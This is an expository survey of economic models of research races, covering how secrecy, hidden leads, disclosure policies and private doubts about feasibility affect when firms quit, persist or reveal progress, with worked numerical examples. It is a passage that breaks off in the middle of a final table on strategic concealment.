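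A reward for each battle changes this. Suppose the final prize is worth 10 and each battle is worth 1. When the laggard is one battle behind, winning the next battle is worth up to 11 to the leader but only 1 to the laggard, so the laggard usually makes no effort and has only about a 5% chance of winning. When the laggard is two or more battles behind, the leader would still be ahead after a loss, so both firms are competing only for the reward of 1 and each has a 50% chance. A laggard can therefore narrow a large gap fairly easily but has trouble catching up once it is one battle behind.

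In this model, the laggard's expected profit is zero throughout. It keeps fighting because the reward for each battle covers its expected spending, and by continuing it may eventually win the final prize. Konrad and Kovenock suggest that the reward in a research race could be knowledge that lowers the cost of a firm's other products. In that case, a laggard's continued spending would be only weak evidence that it expects to win.

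### Laggards who become favourites

In the two-breakthrough race, a laggard that stays wins a quarter of the time. *The Last Shall Be First* (Arnold, Möller and Roux, 2025) identifies situations in which the firm with an early advantage isn't the most likely winner. The firms in its model don't know how much the innovation is worth, and the leader and the laggard revise their estimates in opposite directions during the race.

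This could happen, for example, if each firm had its own information about the prize. A firm that fell behind might conclude that its rival had worked hard because of good news, and raise its own estimate of the prize. The leader might conclude that its rival had held back because of bad news, and lower its estimate. The firm that was behind would then have more reason to work than the leader.

Arnold and colleagues find that a more intense contest makes such reversals easier, even though it also increases the leader's advantage. They use this to challenge the view that laggards need support to remain competitive. Their result is about who wins, but a change in beliefs about the prize would also affect who quits. In the two-breakthrough race, a laggard that valued the prize at 2.8 would quit when its rival made the first breakthrough, unless that breakthrough raised its valuation to 3.1.

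## Hidden leads and what a laggard infers

At a prize of 2.8, a laggard in the two-breakthrough race quits as soon as it learns that its rival has made the first breakthrough. If the rival keeps its results secret, a firm can only infer its position from how long the race has gone on without a winner. It then drops out when its belief that it is behind reaches a threshold, and that belief grows while it waits for a success of its own.

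### What a firm can infer from silence

Suppose that only the final win is public and, for now, that the rival never quits. As before, each breakthrough takes a year on average and staying in the race costs 1 a year.

If nobody has won after t years, the rival has made either one breakthrough or none, because a second would have ended the race. When breakthroughs arrive at an average rate of one a year, one breakthrough in t years is t times as likely as none, so the probability that the rival has one is t/(1 + t). This probability is a third after six months, a half after one year and three quarters after three years. For a firm with no breakthrough, this is also the probability that it is behind.

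The general rule comes from Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir (2019), in *Designing Dynamic Contests*. If q is the belief that the rival has made its first breakthrough, λ the rate of first breakthroughs and μ the rate of second ones, then for a rival working at full effort Bimpikis and colleagues have

dq/dt = (1 − q)(λ − qμ).

The λ term raises the belief because the rival has had more time to succeed, while the qμ term lowers it because a rival that was ahead might well have won by now. When the two rates are equal, the belief keeps rising towards certainty. When second breakthroughs come faster than first ones, it levels off at λ/μ. For example, if the first breakthrough takes a year on average and the second takes six months, a firm never puts the probability that its rival is ahead above 1/2.

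These beliefs follow from Bayes' rule at every point in the race. The arbitrary beliefs in Rasmusen's entry game can't arise here, because the only public event is a win, which is always possible.

### When the firm gives up

To decide whether to stay, the firm has to know what its own first breakthrough would be worth. If the rival already has one, the breakthrough draws the firm level, which is worth 0.9. If the rival has none, the firm takes the lead, but the rival doesn't know this and keeps working. The firm is then equally likely to win 2.8 or to have the rival draw level, which leaves it with 0.9, and it pays 0.5 on average until one of these happens. This hidden lead is worth 1.35, compared with 1.8 for a leader whose rival sees the lead and quits.

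A breakthrough costs 1 on average. The firm expects it to be worth 1.35 − 0.45q, which starts at 1.35 and falls as the belief q grows. The expected value equals the cost when q reaches 7/9, after 3.5 years. If the firm has had no breakthrough by then, it quits, because its prospects would only get worse.

The date is very sensitive to the prize.

| Prize | Belief at which the firm quits | Time it works without a breakthrough |
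|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 14% | 2 months |
| 2.5 | 33% | 6 months |
| 2.6 | 50% | 1 year |
| 2.8 | 78% | 3.5 years |
| 2.9 | 89% | 8.5 years |

If the prize is above 3, the firm never quits, because it would stay even if it were sure it was behind. If the prize is below about 2.33, the firm doesn't start against a rival that never quits.

In the visible race, a firm quits immediately after a rival's success, whereas in the hidden race its exit date depends only on how long it has gone without a success of its own. An outsider watching the hidden race would therefore see no particular pattern of exits just after competitors' breakthroughs, even though every firm that quit did so because it increasingly suspected it was behind.

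A laggard that would quit at once if it could see its rival's lead may never quit if the lead is hidden. Suppose the second breakthrough takes six months on average instead of a year, and the prize is 2.2. Drawing level with a visible leader would be worth only 0.85, so the laggard would quit. But if the lead is hidden, the laggard never thinks the chance that it is behind is more than a half. Its next breakthrough is therefore always worth at least 1.13 in expectation, and it keeps working until somebody wins.

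### Staying too long and leaving too soon

At a prize of 2.8, a firm whose rival has secretly moved ahead keeps working for about six months on average before it either draws level or loses. It has an even chance of drawing level, which is worth 0.9, and it spends about 0.5 on the attempt, so not knowing that it is behind leaves it 0.05 worse off on average. The leader is worse off by 0.45, because its position is worth 1.35 when the laggard stays in the race and 1.8 when the laggard leaves.

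A firm can also quit when it isn't behind. When the firm gives up after 3.5 years, there is a 2/9 chance that the rival has no breakthrough either. In that case, both are where they were at the start, and the firm abandons a position that would be worth 0.15 if it knew the rival had no breakthrough.

Which mistake matters more depends on the prize. At a prize of 2.8, the firm quits if it has made no progress after 3.5 years. Few races last that long without the firm making progress, so it quits in only about one race in 240, whereas one firm always drops out when leads are visible. At a prize of 2.4, the firm quits after two months without progress, which happens in about 84% of races. The rival has usually made no progress by then either, so six out of seven of these exits are from races in which the firms are level.

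Secrecy therefore keeps laggards in the race when the prize is large enough for a firm to keep working despite serious doubts about its position, but when the prize barely justifies entry, even a slight suspicion that it is behind is enough to make a firm leave.

### If the rival may also quit

These dates depend on the assumption that the rival never leaves. Suppose instead that, at a prize of 2.8, the firm expected its rival to quit after 3.5 years without a breakthrough. If the rival had left, the firm's own breakthrough would be worth 1.8 instead of 1.35. The firm's expected value at that date would be 7/9 × 0.9 + 2/9 × 1.8 = 1.1, more than the cost, so the firm would stay. Each further month without a winner would also make it more likely that the rival had gone.

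The rival can reason in the same way, so the two firms can't both plan to quit on the same date. Bimpikis and colleagues sketch a solution for firms that can work at any pace between zero and full effort. Both work at full effort until a certain date. After that, a firm without a breakthrough slows to a fraction qμ/λ of full effort, the pace at which the belief stops rising. Neither firm quits. Each keeps working because it might still be level with its rival, and the slower pace limits its losses if it is behind.

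In the two-breakthrough race, this belief settles at V − 2 when the prize V is between 2 and 3. At a prize of 2.8, a firm works at full effort for four years and then at 80% effort. At a prize of 2.4, it works at full effort for eight months and then at 40% effort. There is a 44% chance that, after those eight months, the race is still open and the firm still has no breakthrough.

When the prize is smaller, this result differs greatly from the case where the rival never quits. The firm that would have left after two months now works at full effort for eight, because it expects its rival to slow down too. A company that seems from outside to be losing interest may have cut its spending because it is unsure of its position.

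### Hiding only the latest effort

Much less secrecy is enough to prevent epsilon-preemption. In one model by Fudenberg and colleagues, firms add one or two units of knowledge per period. Each firm knows how far ahead or behind it is at the start of a period, but can't see what its rival does during that period.

The prize is again 90, and adding one unit of knowledge costs 8 while adding two costs 20. The leader needs one more unit and the laggard needs two. If both finish in the same period, the firm with more knowledge gets the patent, and a coin toss decides a tie. The laggard's only hope is to add two units while the leader adds one. They would then tie, giving the laggard an even chance at 90 for a cost of 20, an expected gain of 25. If the leader also adds two, the laggard loses the 20 it spent.

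Neither firm is predictable in equilibrium. If the laggard knew the leader would add one unit, it would add two, and the leader would then want to add two as well. But if the laggard knew the leader would add two, it would quit, and the leader would go back to adding one. The leader therefore adds two units 56% of the time, while the laggard quits 73% of the time and adds two units otherwise. The laggard catches the leader in about 12% of cases. If the leader could see the laggard speed up and respond within the same period, the laggard would always quit.

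This kind of secrecy helps only a laggard that is close, because the gap is visible. A firm two units behind still quits, since even its best effort would leave it one unit behind, and that position is worth nothing on average. A larger prize makes the leader hurry more often against a laggard one unit behind. At a prize of 180, the leader would add two units 78% of the time in the final period.

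The laggard's expected profit is zero in this model, however small the gap. Fudenberg and colleagues don't insist on this result, arguing that it would fail if discovery were uncertain enough and information arrived slowly enough. They point to Lee and Wilde's race, where firms in effect never learn what their rivals are doing and more than one can make a profit. The hidden two-breakthrough race supports their caution. After two years without success, a firm has a two-in-three chance of being behind, but at a prize of 2.8 it still expects a small profit from staying.

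### When firms choose where to finish

Secrecy has a different effect when firms can decide when to end the race. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) studies two firms that each improve an innovation in secret. Either firm can end the race at any moment by patenting what it has. A firm that waits may develop a better innovation, but its rival may patent first.

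In the equilibria they find, a firm patents once the value of its innovation passes a threshold, and this threshold falls over time. A firm learns only that its rival hasn't patented yet, so the rival's innovation must be below the current threshold, but the rival has also had more time to improve. As the race goes on, the firm grows more confident that its rival is just short of the threshold and that the rival's next improvement, however small, will end the race. The firm therefore becomes willing to patent something less valuable.

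Suppose improvements come once a year on average and are worth 1 on average, with small ones more common than large ones. Research costs 0.6 a year, the interest rate is 5% and the loser gets nothing. Under Hopenhayn and Squintani's equations, the patenting threshold then starts at about 0.80 and falls towards 0.38. If each firm could see the other's innovation, the race would end by the time the two innovations were worth 0.76 together. Each firm would see the other getting close to patenting and try to patent first, which would lead both to patent earlier still. Secrecy weakens this effect because neither firm knows how close the other is.

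Hopenhayn and Squintani conclude that races last longer when progress is private. Firms in their model choose how good an innovation to finish with, and secrecy lets them hold out for a better one. In the two-breakthrough race, however, the finish is fixed, and secrecy shortens the race by keeping two firms at work instead of one. At a prize of 2.8, hiding progress cuts the average race from 18 months to 15.

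Secrecy's effect on profits differs too. In the two-breakthrough race, secrecy reduces each firm's expected profit from 0.40 to 0.15 because the firms pay for more duplicated work. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that competing firms patent too early for their own joint profit, at least when the loser's payoff doesn't depend on how good the winner's innovation is. Secrecy delays patenting, which brings the timing closer to what a single owner of both firms would choose. *Potential competition in preemption games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2012) reaches a similar conclusion for the case where a firm doesn't know whether it has a rival until that rival moves. Private information tends to reduce the profits that firms waste in trying to be first.

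None of this shows that laggards stay in the race under secrecy. Hopenhayn and Squintani assume that patenting an existing innovation is always better than dropping out, and they treat research budgets as public, so no firm has to guess whether its rival is still working. Races last longer in their model because firms wait longer to patent.

They suggest that growing industrial espionage may help explain why patenting accelerated from the mid-1980s, since leaks would make firms more afraid of losing the race. They regard this as a complement to other explanations, including a change in the law that favoured patent holders. They also note that computer and communications firms have had fewer patents but more citations than mechanical and chemical firms, which would fit greater uncertainty about rivals in newer fields. Both points are suggestive at best, and these industries differ in many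 ways besides secrecy.

### When an organiser should publish progress

Sometimes a third party decides what the firms can see. The organiser of a research contest, for example, may keep a public leaderboard, announce only the winner, or report at intervals. Bimpikis and colleagues ask which of these gets the best result for a given prize budget.

Bimpikis and colleagues consider a case in which everyone knows the goal is achievable, but the prize is too small to keep a visible laggard working. The organiser wants the result quickly and would like both firms to stay. Publishing every breakthrough immediately makes the laggard quit. Publishing nothing avoids this, but firms slow down as they begin to suspect they are behind. The paper argues informally that announcements at intervals can do better than either. Firms work at full effort between announcements. If an announcement reveals that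 neither firm has made progress, their suspicions disappear and the race starts afresh. If both have made the first breakthrough by then, both stay to the end.

Their argument assumes that the later stage of the contest is shorter than the earlier one. It gives these averages when applied to the two-breakthrough race, where the stages are equally long. Spending is the total for both firms.

| Announcements | Length at a prize of 2.8 | Spending | Length at a prize of 2.4 | Spending |
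|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 1.50 years | 2.00 | 1.50 years | 2.00 |
| Every six months | 1.40 years | 2.21 | 1.40 years | 2.21 |
| None | 1.25 years | 2.50 | 1.51 years | 2.37 |

With the larger prize, complete secrecy is fastest. Firms almost never become suspicious enough to slow down, so an announcement can only make a laggard quit. With the smaller prize, complete secrecy is the slowest of the three policies and costs more than immediate publication. Announcing every six months is about five weeks faster than either extreme. This fits the claim by Bimpikis and colleagues, which they say holds for some prize budgets but not all.

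The organiser's interest also differs from the firms'. In both columns, the firms together earn the most from immediate publication because it prevents the most duplicated work. A leader also has its own reason to want its progress known, because the news would make its rival quit. But firms that choose what to disclose don't always reveal everything. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), they announce a success if it comes early and conceal it if it comes later.

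Publishing has another benefit when nobody is sure the goal can be reached, because a firm learns from its rival's breakthrough that the first stage is possible. The drawback is that a leaderboard with no breakthroughs discourages everyone. Bimpikis and colleagues have formal results for this case, comparing contests in which the published version offers a final prize just large enough to keep a laggard working after its rival's success. With the rates and costs of the two-breakthrough race, their formula gives a prize of 3, the same threshold as before.

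With equal budgets, secrecy makes it more likely that somebody finishes, because firms keep trying for longer without a success. Publication makes successful contests end sooner, because no firm gives up once its rival has shown that the first stage can be done. Staying silent until a fixed date, then revealing any progress made so far and publishing everything after that, works better for the organiser than immediate publication. It also works better than complete secrecy when the second stage is very long and the firms start out pessimistic enough. Under similar conditions, a fixed date works better than announcing progress after a random delay.

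The best disclosure policy depends on what else the organiser can change. In *Dynamic Development Contests*, Khorasani, Körpeoğlu and Krishnan (2024) let the reward vary during the contest and find that an organiser with enough money can minimise expected development time through rewards. One with too little should spend its whole budget and also reveal each change in the state of the competition immediately with some probability, which stays the same or rises as the contest goes on.

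Real contests have used both leaderboards and periods of silence. Netflix offered a prize for improving on its own algorithm by 10%, with smaller annual prizes for progress along the way. Teams could post their results on a public leaderboard at any time, but Bimpikis and colleagues observe that most posted close to the annual deadline, and regard this as a silent period that the teams in effect created. The teams may just have finished their work near the deadline, but their rivals would have known just as little about their progress in that case. The software company MathWorks imposed silence by opening its programming contests with a "Darkness" segment, during which participants could not yet share their progress.

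## Private doubts and what a rival's exit reveals

In most of the races discussed so far, the research was certain to succeed eventually, and firms doubted only whether they would be first. A firm may also doubt that the research can succeed at all. A lack of progress then discourages even a firm with no rivals, and a rival's results are evidence about the firm's own prospects.

Suppose both firms in the two-breakthrough race start out 80% confident that the project is feasible. If it is, each firm's next breakthrough takes a year on average, as before. If it isn't, neither firm ever makes one. Both firms see every breakthrough, and the first one proves that the project is feasible. With a prize of 2.8, it also makes the rival quit and gives the leader a position worth 1.8. A year of work costs 1, so a firm should continue only while it is at least 56% confident. A firm working alone reaches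 that point after 14 months without a breakthrough. Two firms reach it after seven months, because each also learns from the other's failures, and both then quit even though neither is behind.

*Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) models firms that choose how much to spend. As time passes without success, the firms become more pessimistic, cut their spending and may leave. For a given level of confidence, firms tend to spend more when they have more competitors. But the number of firms also affects how quickly confidence changes, so an extra competitor could raise or lower a firm's spending at a particular date.

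### When a rival's success is encouraging

A rival's breakthrough puts a firm behind, but it may also show that the project is easier than the firm feared. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, sums up the second effect as "If you can do that, why not me?" Which effect is stronger depends partly on how much the firm doubted the project beforehand.

When the prize is 3.2, leading is worth 1.65 and drawing level with the leader is worth 1.10. A firm that was 90% confident expected to gain about 1.49 from a year of work before its rival's breakthrough, and expects 1.10 afterwards. For a firm that was only 50% confident, the expected gain rises from 0.83 to 1.10. A year of work costs 1, so the less confident firm had reason to continue only after its rival succeeded. Choi's model doesn't let a firm return after quitting, but he notes that a firm might want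 to in this situation.

Dosis and Muthoo (2019), in *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition*, let firms stop and restart freely in a race much like this one. With the costs and success rates used here, the prize needed to keep a laggard working after its rival's first success is again 3.

Their most surprising result is that a smaller prize can revive research. Suppose both firms are 60% confident and neither has made a breakthrough. At a prize of 3.1, a laggard would stay and compete, so the leader's position would be worth only 1.58. A 60% chance of that doesn't cover the cost of 1, so neither firm does research. At a prize of 2.9, the laggard would quit, so the leader's position would be worth 1.90 and both firms have a reason to try.

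Dosis and Muthoo illustrate the encouraging effect with superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. In 1986, Bednorz and Müller announced superconductivity in a ceramic at 35 kelvin, a higher temperature than physicists had thought possible. Another group soon reached about 90 kelvin, and hundreds of scientists rushed into the field. This shows that a success can attract competitors, although many of these scientists were newcomers rather than laggards deciding whether to stay.

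### What staying and quitting reveal

A firm may also have evidence that its rival can't see. *Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) studies a race to a single discovery whose rate of arrival is unknown. Each firm receives one private signal about that rate at the start. After that, it sees only whether anyone has won and whether its rival is still in the race. Quitting is permanent. Because there are no intermediate stages, neither firm is ever ahead, and a firm quits only because it has lost confidence in the project.

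An earlier version, Moscarini and Squintani (2007), *Competitive Experimentation with Private Information*, has formulas for working through an example. Suppose each firm runs a private pilot experiment before the race, and the pilot succeeds at the same unknown rate as the main project, so a quick success is good news. Before the pilots, the firms expect a rate of one success a year on average but are very unsure of it. The prize is 2 and research costs 1 a year. Firm A's pilot takes 24 months to succeed and firm B's takes 12.

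In equilibrium, a firm with a better pilot result plans to stay longer. Given its result, A quits after about 13 months if B is still there. Just before then, B knows only that A's pilot took less than about 24 months, and it may have taken much less. B therefore expects to gain 1.21 a year from continuing and plans to stay for 21 months if A does too.

When A quits at 13 months, B can work out A's result from the date. A's pilot took 24 months, the worst result B still thought possible. B's expected gain drops from 1.21 a year to 0.97, which is less than the cost, so B quits immediately. If the firms had shared their results at the start, both would have left after 12 months. B regrets having stayed, which Moscarini and Squintani call the survivor's curse.

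The survivor doesn't always quit as soon as its rival does. If B's pilot had taken only three months, B would see A leave and still stay until about month 20, though it had planned to stay until month 28. In this case A would regret leaving, because if the firms had known both results, they would have continued until month 16 or 17, about three months longer than A did.

A firm's decision to enter the race also reveals something about its pilot result. In this example, a firm whose pilot took more than about 46 months doesn't enter. If one firm stays out, the other leaves at once, however good its own result, because it expects to gain at most 0.83 a year. In the more general 2010 model, a firm with very good evidence may carry on alone, while one with middling evidence enters only if its rival does.

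Either firm could make the discovery at any time, and a rival's decision to stay is evidence only that the project is promising. In a war of attrition, a rival's persistence is bad news because the more determined side wins. Firms therefore stay in this race longer than they would in a war of attrition.

### Exits that happen together

If all the evidence were public, a firm with higher costs or worse research would leave before a more efficient one. With private evidence, the two may leave almost together, because one firm's exit makes the other lose confidence. Moscarini and Squintani propose a test based on this. If very different firms abandon the same research at the same time, they probably had private information about its prospects. Very similar firms leaving at very different times would also suggest private information.

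The "fifth-generation" computer projects of the 1980s tried to build machines that performed many calculations in parallel. Programmes in Japan, the United States, Britain and continental Europe all started in the mid-1980s and gave up in the early 1990s. The few machines they produced had failed commercially, and such a public failure could have discouraged all of them at once, even if none had any private information. The test works only if an outsider can rule out shared bad news of this kind.

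### Whether secrecy reduces research

Firms tend to keep promising results to themselves. Moscarini and Squintani cite a 1994 survey of 1,478 American manufacturing laboratories, which found that firms typically relied on secrecy and lead time to protect the profits from their inventions. The 2007 version of their paper concludes that this secrecy slows innovation, but the support for that conclusion is more limited than it sounds.

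A single owner who knew both firms' results would run both laboratories until the same date. When B's pilot takes three months, the owner would run each laboratory for about 16.5 months, or 33 in total. Under secrecy, A works for 13 months and B for 20, which also makes 33. The total amount of research is the same, but some of it happens later, which matters to anyone who wants the discovery soon. When B's pilot takes 12 months, secrecy leads to too much research, because each firm works for 13 months and the owner would stop both laboratories at 12.

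The 2007 paper finds that, averaged over all possible results, there is too little research if the project looks promising enough and society is impatient enough, and too much if the project looks poor or society is very patient. It measures research by its cost, discounting later spending. The 2010 article drops the general claim and notes only that the two kinds of regret push total research in opposite directions.

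### When a rival's silence is bad news

In Moscarini and Squintani's race, staying costs money, so a firm that stays must be fairly optimistic. If waiting is free, a rival's inaction can instead be a sign of bad news. In *Negative results in science* (2021), Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti study two players who watch for bad news about a shared project before paying to launch it. If the project is good, the first to launch takes the whole reward. A player who finds bad news leaves, and the other may not notice. So if one player hasn't launched by a date when it might have, it may have found a problem and left.

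Suppose a launch costs 0.7 and a good project pays 1. Half of all projects are bad, and each player takes a year on average to discover that a project is bad. If the players must publish negative results, both launch after about five months without bad news. If they keep failures private, neither launches for the first ten months, and then each picks a date at random. The players are more cautious when failures are private, partly because each has less information and partly because being first to launch is a bad sign.

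In this model, someone launches a bad project 43% of the time whether the players publish negative results or keep them private, and their expected profit is zero either way. The fear of coming second makes them launch as soon as they expect to break even, so they use the extra information from published results to launch earlier. A regulator who worries more than the players do about failures, such as a drug with harmful side effects, would prefer them to keep negative results private, because the launches would come later.

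These results depend on winner-takes-all competition. Bobtcheff and colleagues find that publication looks better when the firm that finishes second still earns enough. The published version, *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025), adds that welfare is highest when the firms differ most in how much they disclose. A rule that encourages all firms equally to disclose may therefore backfire.

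### Results that arrive late

A firm may see what its rivals are trying long before anyone knows whether it worked. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) models a long sequence of investors who each decide once how much to put into the same uncertain technology. Everyone sees the investments immediately, but each result takes a fixed time to arrive. Without this lag, everyone invests fully until confidence falls to a threshold, and then investment stops for good. With a long enough lag, investment stops and later resumes.

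Suppose an investor is 60% confident that the technology works and needs at least a 30% chance of being first to cover the cost. Earlier investors have experiments under way. If the technology works, there is an even chance that one of these experiments has already succeeded, so the investor has a 30% chance of being first, which is only enough to break even. If all those experiments then fail, confidence in the technology falls to 43%. But nobody is ahead any more, so the next investor has a 43% chance of being first and should invest.

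A more pessimistic investor may therefore enter where a more optimistic one stayed out. Klein and colleagues give the example of Didier Queloz, who joined the search for planets outside the solar system as a doctoral student in 1992. Years of failure had lowered hopes but also discouraged competitors. He and his supervisor, Michel Mayor, found one in 1995 and later shared in a Nobel Prize.

Each investor in the model acts only once, so the model describes a field of research better than it describes a single firm's decision to quit. It still gives a reason to be careful about treating a pause in spending as a permanent exit.

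### Good and bad news in the same exit

When a firm's only doubt is about its position in the race, a rival's exit helps it. In the hidden two-breakthrough race, the exit shows that the rival had no breakthrough and leaves the firm without competition for the second stage. Moscarini and Squintani's race has no second stage, and a discovery is worth 2 whether or not the rival is still working, so the exit brings the survivor only bad news about the project.

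A firm that doubts both its position in the race and the project's feasibility has to weigh these effects. Suppose the prize in the hidden race is 2.8 and the firm has worked for a year without a breakthrough. If the rival is still working, the firm's next breakthrough would be worth about 1.13 on average, provided the project is feasible, so the firm should stay only if it is at least 89% confident that the project is feasible. If the rival has left, the breakthrough would be worth 1.80, and 56% confidence is enough.

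A firm that was 90% confident should therefore stay if the exit lowers its confidence to 60%, and it then has slightly more reason to work than before. If its confidence falls to 50%, it should quit too. How far its confidence falls depends largely on why it thinks the rival left. A rival that ran out of money gives it little reason to doubt the project, but one that closed a well-funded laboratory after a year of failed experiments might give it more.

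## When a leader shows or hides its lead

In most of the races described so far, the rules fixed what each firm could see. A real leader usually has some choice, since it can publish a result, demonstrate a prototype or keep quiet. With a prize of 2.8 in the two-breakthrough race, a visible lead is worth 1.80 and a hidden one 1.35. A leader that could prove its breakthrough at no cost would therefore gain 0.45, because its rival would quit.

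### Why silence looks like weakness

If every leader would prove its lead, a rival can infer that a firm that proves nothing isn't ahead. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, models a salesman who may withhold facts about his product but can't misstate them, and a buyer who can tell when he is withholding something. The buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman does best to report everything. Milgrom notes that Sanford Grossman's argument, published as *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981), is essentially the same.

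Economists call this unravelling, because the firms with the most breakthroughs disclose first and those with fewer then have reason to follow. Suppose a firm is equally likely to have made zero, one, two or three breakthroughs, and its rival assumes that a silent firm has made the average number for silent firms. If no firm reported anything, that average would be 1.5, so firms with two or three would do better to prove it. The average among silent firms would then be 0.5, so a firm with one breakthrough would prove it too. Only firms with none would stay silent, and the rival can work this out.

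In the two-breakthrough race, this reasoning takes only one round. A leader proves its breakthrough immediately, the rival takes silence to mean there has been no breakthrough, and the hidden race plays out like the visible one. Before the race starts, both firms would welcome this, because secrecy lowers their expected profits.

The argument works only if every leader can prove its lead. If only half can, a firm that has seen no winner and no announcement after a year should put the probability that its rival is ahead at a third. That probability would be a half if leaders never announced their leads, and zero with full unravelling. The firm can't settle the matter by asking its rival to prove that it isn't ahead, either. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) points out that a firm has no credible way to show that it has not made a breakthrough.

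### Proof that teaches the rival

Proving a breakthrough may give it away. Suppose disclosure hands the rival the breakthrough with probability s. The firms are then level, which is worth 0.90 to the former leader. Otherwise the rival quits. Disclosure is worth

1.80(1 − s) + 0.90s = 1.80 − 0.90s,

which exceeds 1.35 only if s is below one half. The cut-off is the same for any prize between 2 and 3, because all three values rise in proportion to V − 1. The firm doesn't even need to know that it is ahead. If the rival already has the breakthrough, the position is worth 0.90 whether the firm discloses or not.

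A hint can do as much damage as a full leak. At this prize, a laggard expects to gain 0.90 from a year of work that costs 1, so any hint that speeds its research by more than about 11% keeps it in the race. The leader then faces a faster rival, and the leader's position is worth less than the 1.35 it had under secrecy. If the hint doubles the rival's speed, that position is worth 1.20. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) describes how such gains arise, arguing that once a frontier solution is public, others can adopt it and test refinements component by component.

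A leader wants to prove its result without revealing how it achieved it. Kocourek's examples are a drug company's audited trial results, published without details of the drug, Samsung's video of a working folding phone, and SpaceX's rocket launches. A pending patent application may also work. *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (2025) models a leader that announces one to influence what its rival does in research and in the product market.

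### Rivals that proof does not drive out

When the prize is 3.2, the laggard stays in the race even if it is certain that it is behind. A lead is then worth 1.65 whether or not the laggard can see it, so the leader gains nothing by disclosing it, and loses 0.55 if the breakthrough leaks.

Disclosure can also keep a rival in the race when it would otherwise quit. At this prize, a rival with no breakthrough quits if it is only 50% confident that the project is feasible, but it stays if the leader discloses its success, which shows that the first stage is possible. The leader's position is then worth 1.65, compared with 2.20 if it had kept quiet and the rival had left.

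Kocourek studies a race in which firms adjust their effort but never quit, and can prove they have made a breakthrough without leaking any technical knowledge. A rival with no breakthrough slows down when it sees the proof, but a rival that already has one speeds up because it now knows the firms are level. That rival also keeps its own breakthrough secret from then on, which gives it an advantage over the firm that disclosed. A firm therefore benefits from disclosing only if its rival is probably behind and likely to stay behind.

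Whether a leader reveals its lead depends on how difficult the research is. Kocourek measures difficulty by how much a firm with no competitors could expect, at the start, to earn from the research. Lower expected earnings mean harder research. If they are less than 26.3% of the patent's value, the first firm to succeed reveals immediately. If they are more than 34.8%, neither firm ever reveals. In between, each firm would like the other to reveal first, and they behave much as they would in a war of attrition. These thresholds come from numerical solutions for one particular cost function, so the exact figures matter less than the order of the three cases.

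### Showing middling results and hiding the best

Leaders with the strongest results may have the most reason to hide them. In *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, Gill (2004) considers a leader that has an intermediate result while its rival is still waiting for one. Each must then decide whether to pay for development. The leader can disclose its result for a small fee, but the rival can't see whether the leader develops it. A firm that meant to stop wouldn't pay the fee, so disclosure shows that the leader is committed to development. But disclosure also helps a rival whose own result turns out worse to close part of the gap.

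Suppose firms score results from 0 to 1, development costs 0.4, and a firm keeps 60% of its product's value if both firms launch products. Disclosure closes half of the gap. Gill's equations then give the following plan for the leader.

| Leader's result | What the leader does |
|---|---|
| Below 0.09 | Abandons the project and discloses nothing |
| 0.09 to 0.45 | Continues and discloses |
| Above 0.45 | Continues and discloses nothing |

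After a disclosure, the rival continues only if its own result, including any help from the leader's, is at least 0.33, but after silence it needs only 0.22. Unravelling fails here because a silent leader could be among the worst firms or the best. In this example, after silence, the rival should put an 86% probability on the leader still being in the race with a result too good to share. Gans (2026) similarly finds, in *Competitive Exposure and Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, that entrepreneurs choosing between public and quiet tests of a new venture may become less visible as they grow more confident.

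If leaks are small enough, even the best results are worth disclosing. If development costs 0.3 or less in this example, both firms always continue, so the leader has no reason to disclose anything. In some markets with tougher competition, the rival already assumes the leader is continuing, so silence deters it just as well as disclosure. The journal version, *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2008), also finds that when development costs are low, the leader can deter its rival without disclosing.

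Gill suggests that Boeing's early publicity for the 7E7 Dreamliner may have been strategic disclosure. Boeing announced the concept in December 2002, about six years before the aircraft was due to enter service. The next month, it issued a press release presenting the aircraft's new designation as a signal of its commitment, and it released technical details in June. The publicity fits the theory, but Boeing also needed to interest customers and would probably have published much of this anyway.

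### Why a bigger prize can favour secrecy

A rival that learns it is behind may change its plan instead of quitting. In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) study two firms that can develop a product directly with an old technology or first do research on a faster one. They give the example of Covid vaccines, which companies could develop with established viral-vector methods or, after more research, with mRNA. In their model, the old technology is profitable enough that neither firm ever leaves the race.

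Suppose direct development takes six years on average, while research into a new technology takes three and development with that technology takes one more. Research is then the faster route for a firm with no rival. But if a rival already has the new technology, it will probably finish within a year or so. A firm that keeps researching then has a 12.5% chance of winning, while one that switches to direct development has a 14.3% chance. A firm that sees its rival's discovery should therefore switch, which Kim and Poggi call the fall-back strategy. If discoveries are secret, the firm's estimate of the probability that its rival has made one never exceeds a third, so it keeps researching.

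The leader can exploit this mistake by concealing the discovery, or it can patent the new technology and license it to the rival. Licensing shortens the rest of the race from about ten and a half months to six, which saves the two firms 0.75 in total if each spends 1 a year. Kim and Poggi assume that the leader can set the fee as high as the rival will accept. But the rival learns from the patent that it is behind, so it will refuse any deal that leaves it worse off than switching to direct development.

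The table gives expected profits from the moment of the discovery. It assumes that the rival doesn't have the new technology yet, and that a firm can always keep using a technology it developed itself, even if the other firm patents it.

| | Prize of 20 | Prize of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival, if it knows and switches | 2.00 | 13.43 |
| Rival, if it doesn't know and keeps researching | 1.63 | 11.63 |
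| Leader, if it patents and licenses | 17.00 | 85.57 |
| Leader, if it conceals | 16.63 | 86.63 |

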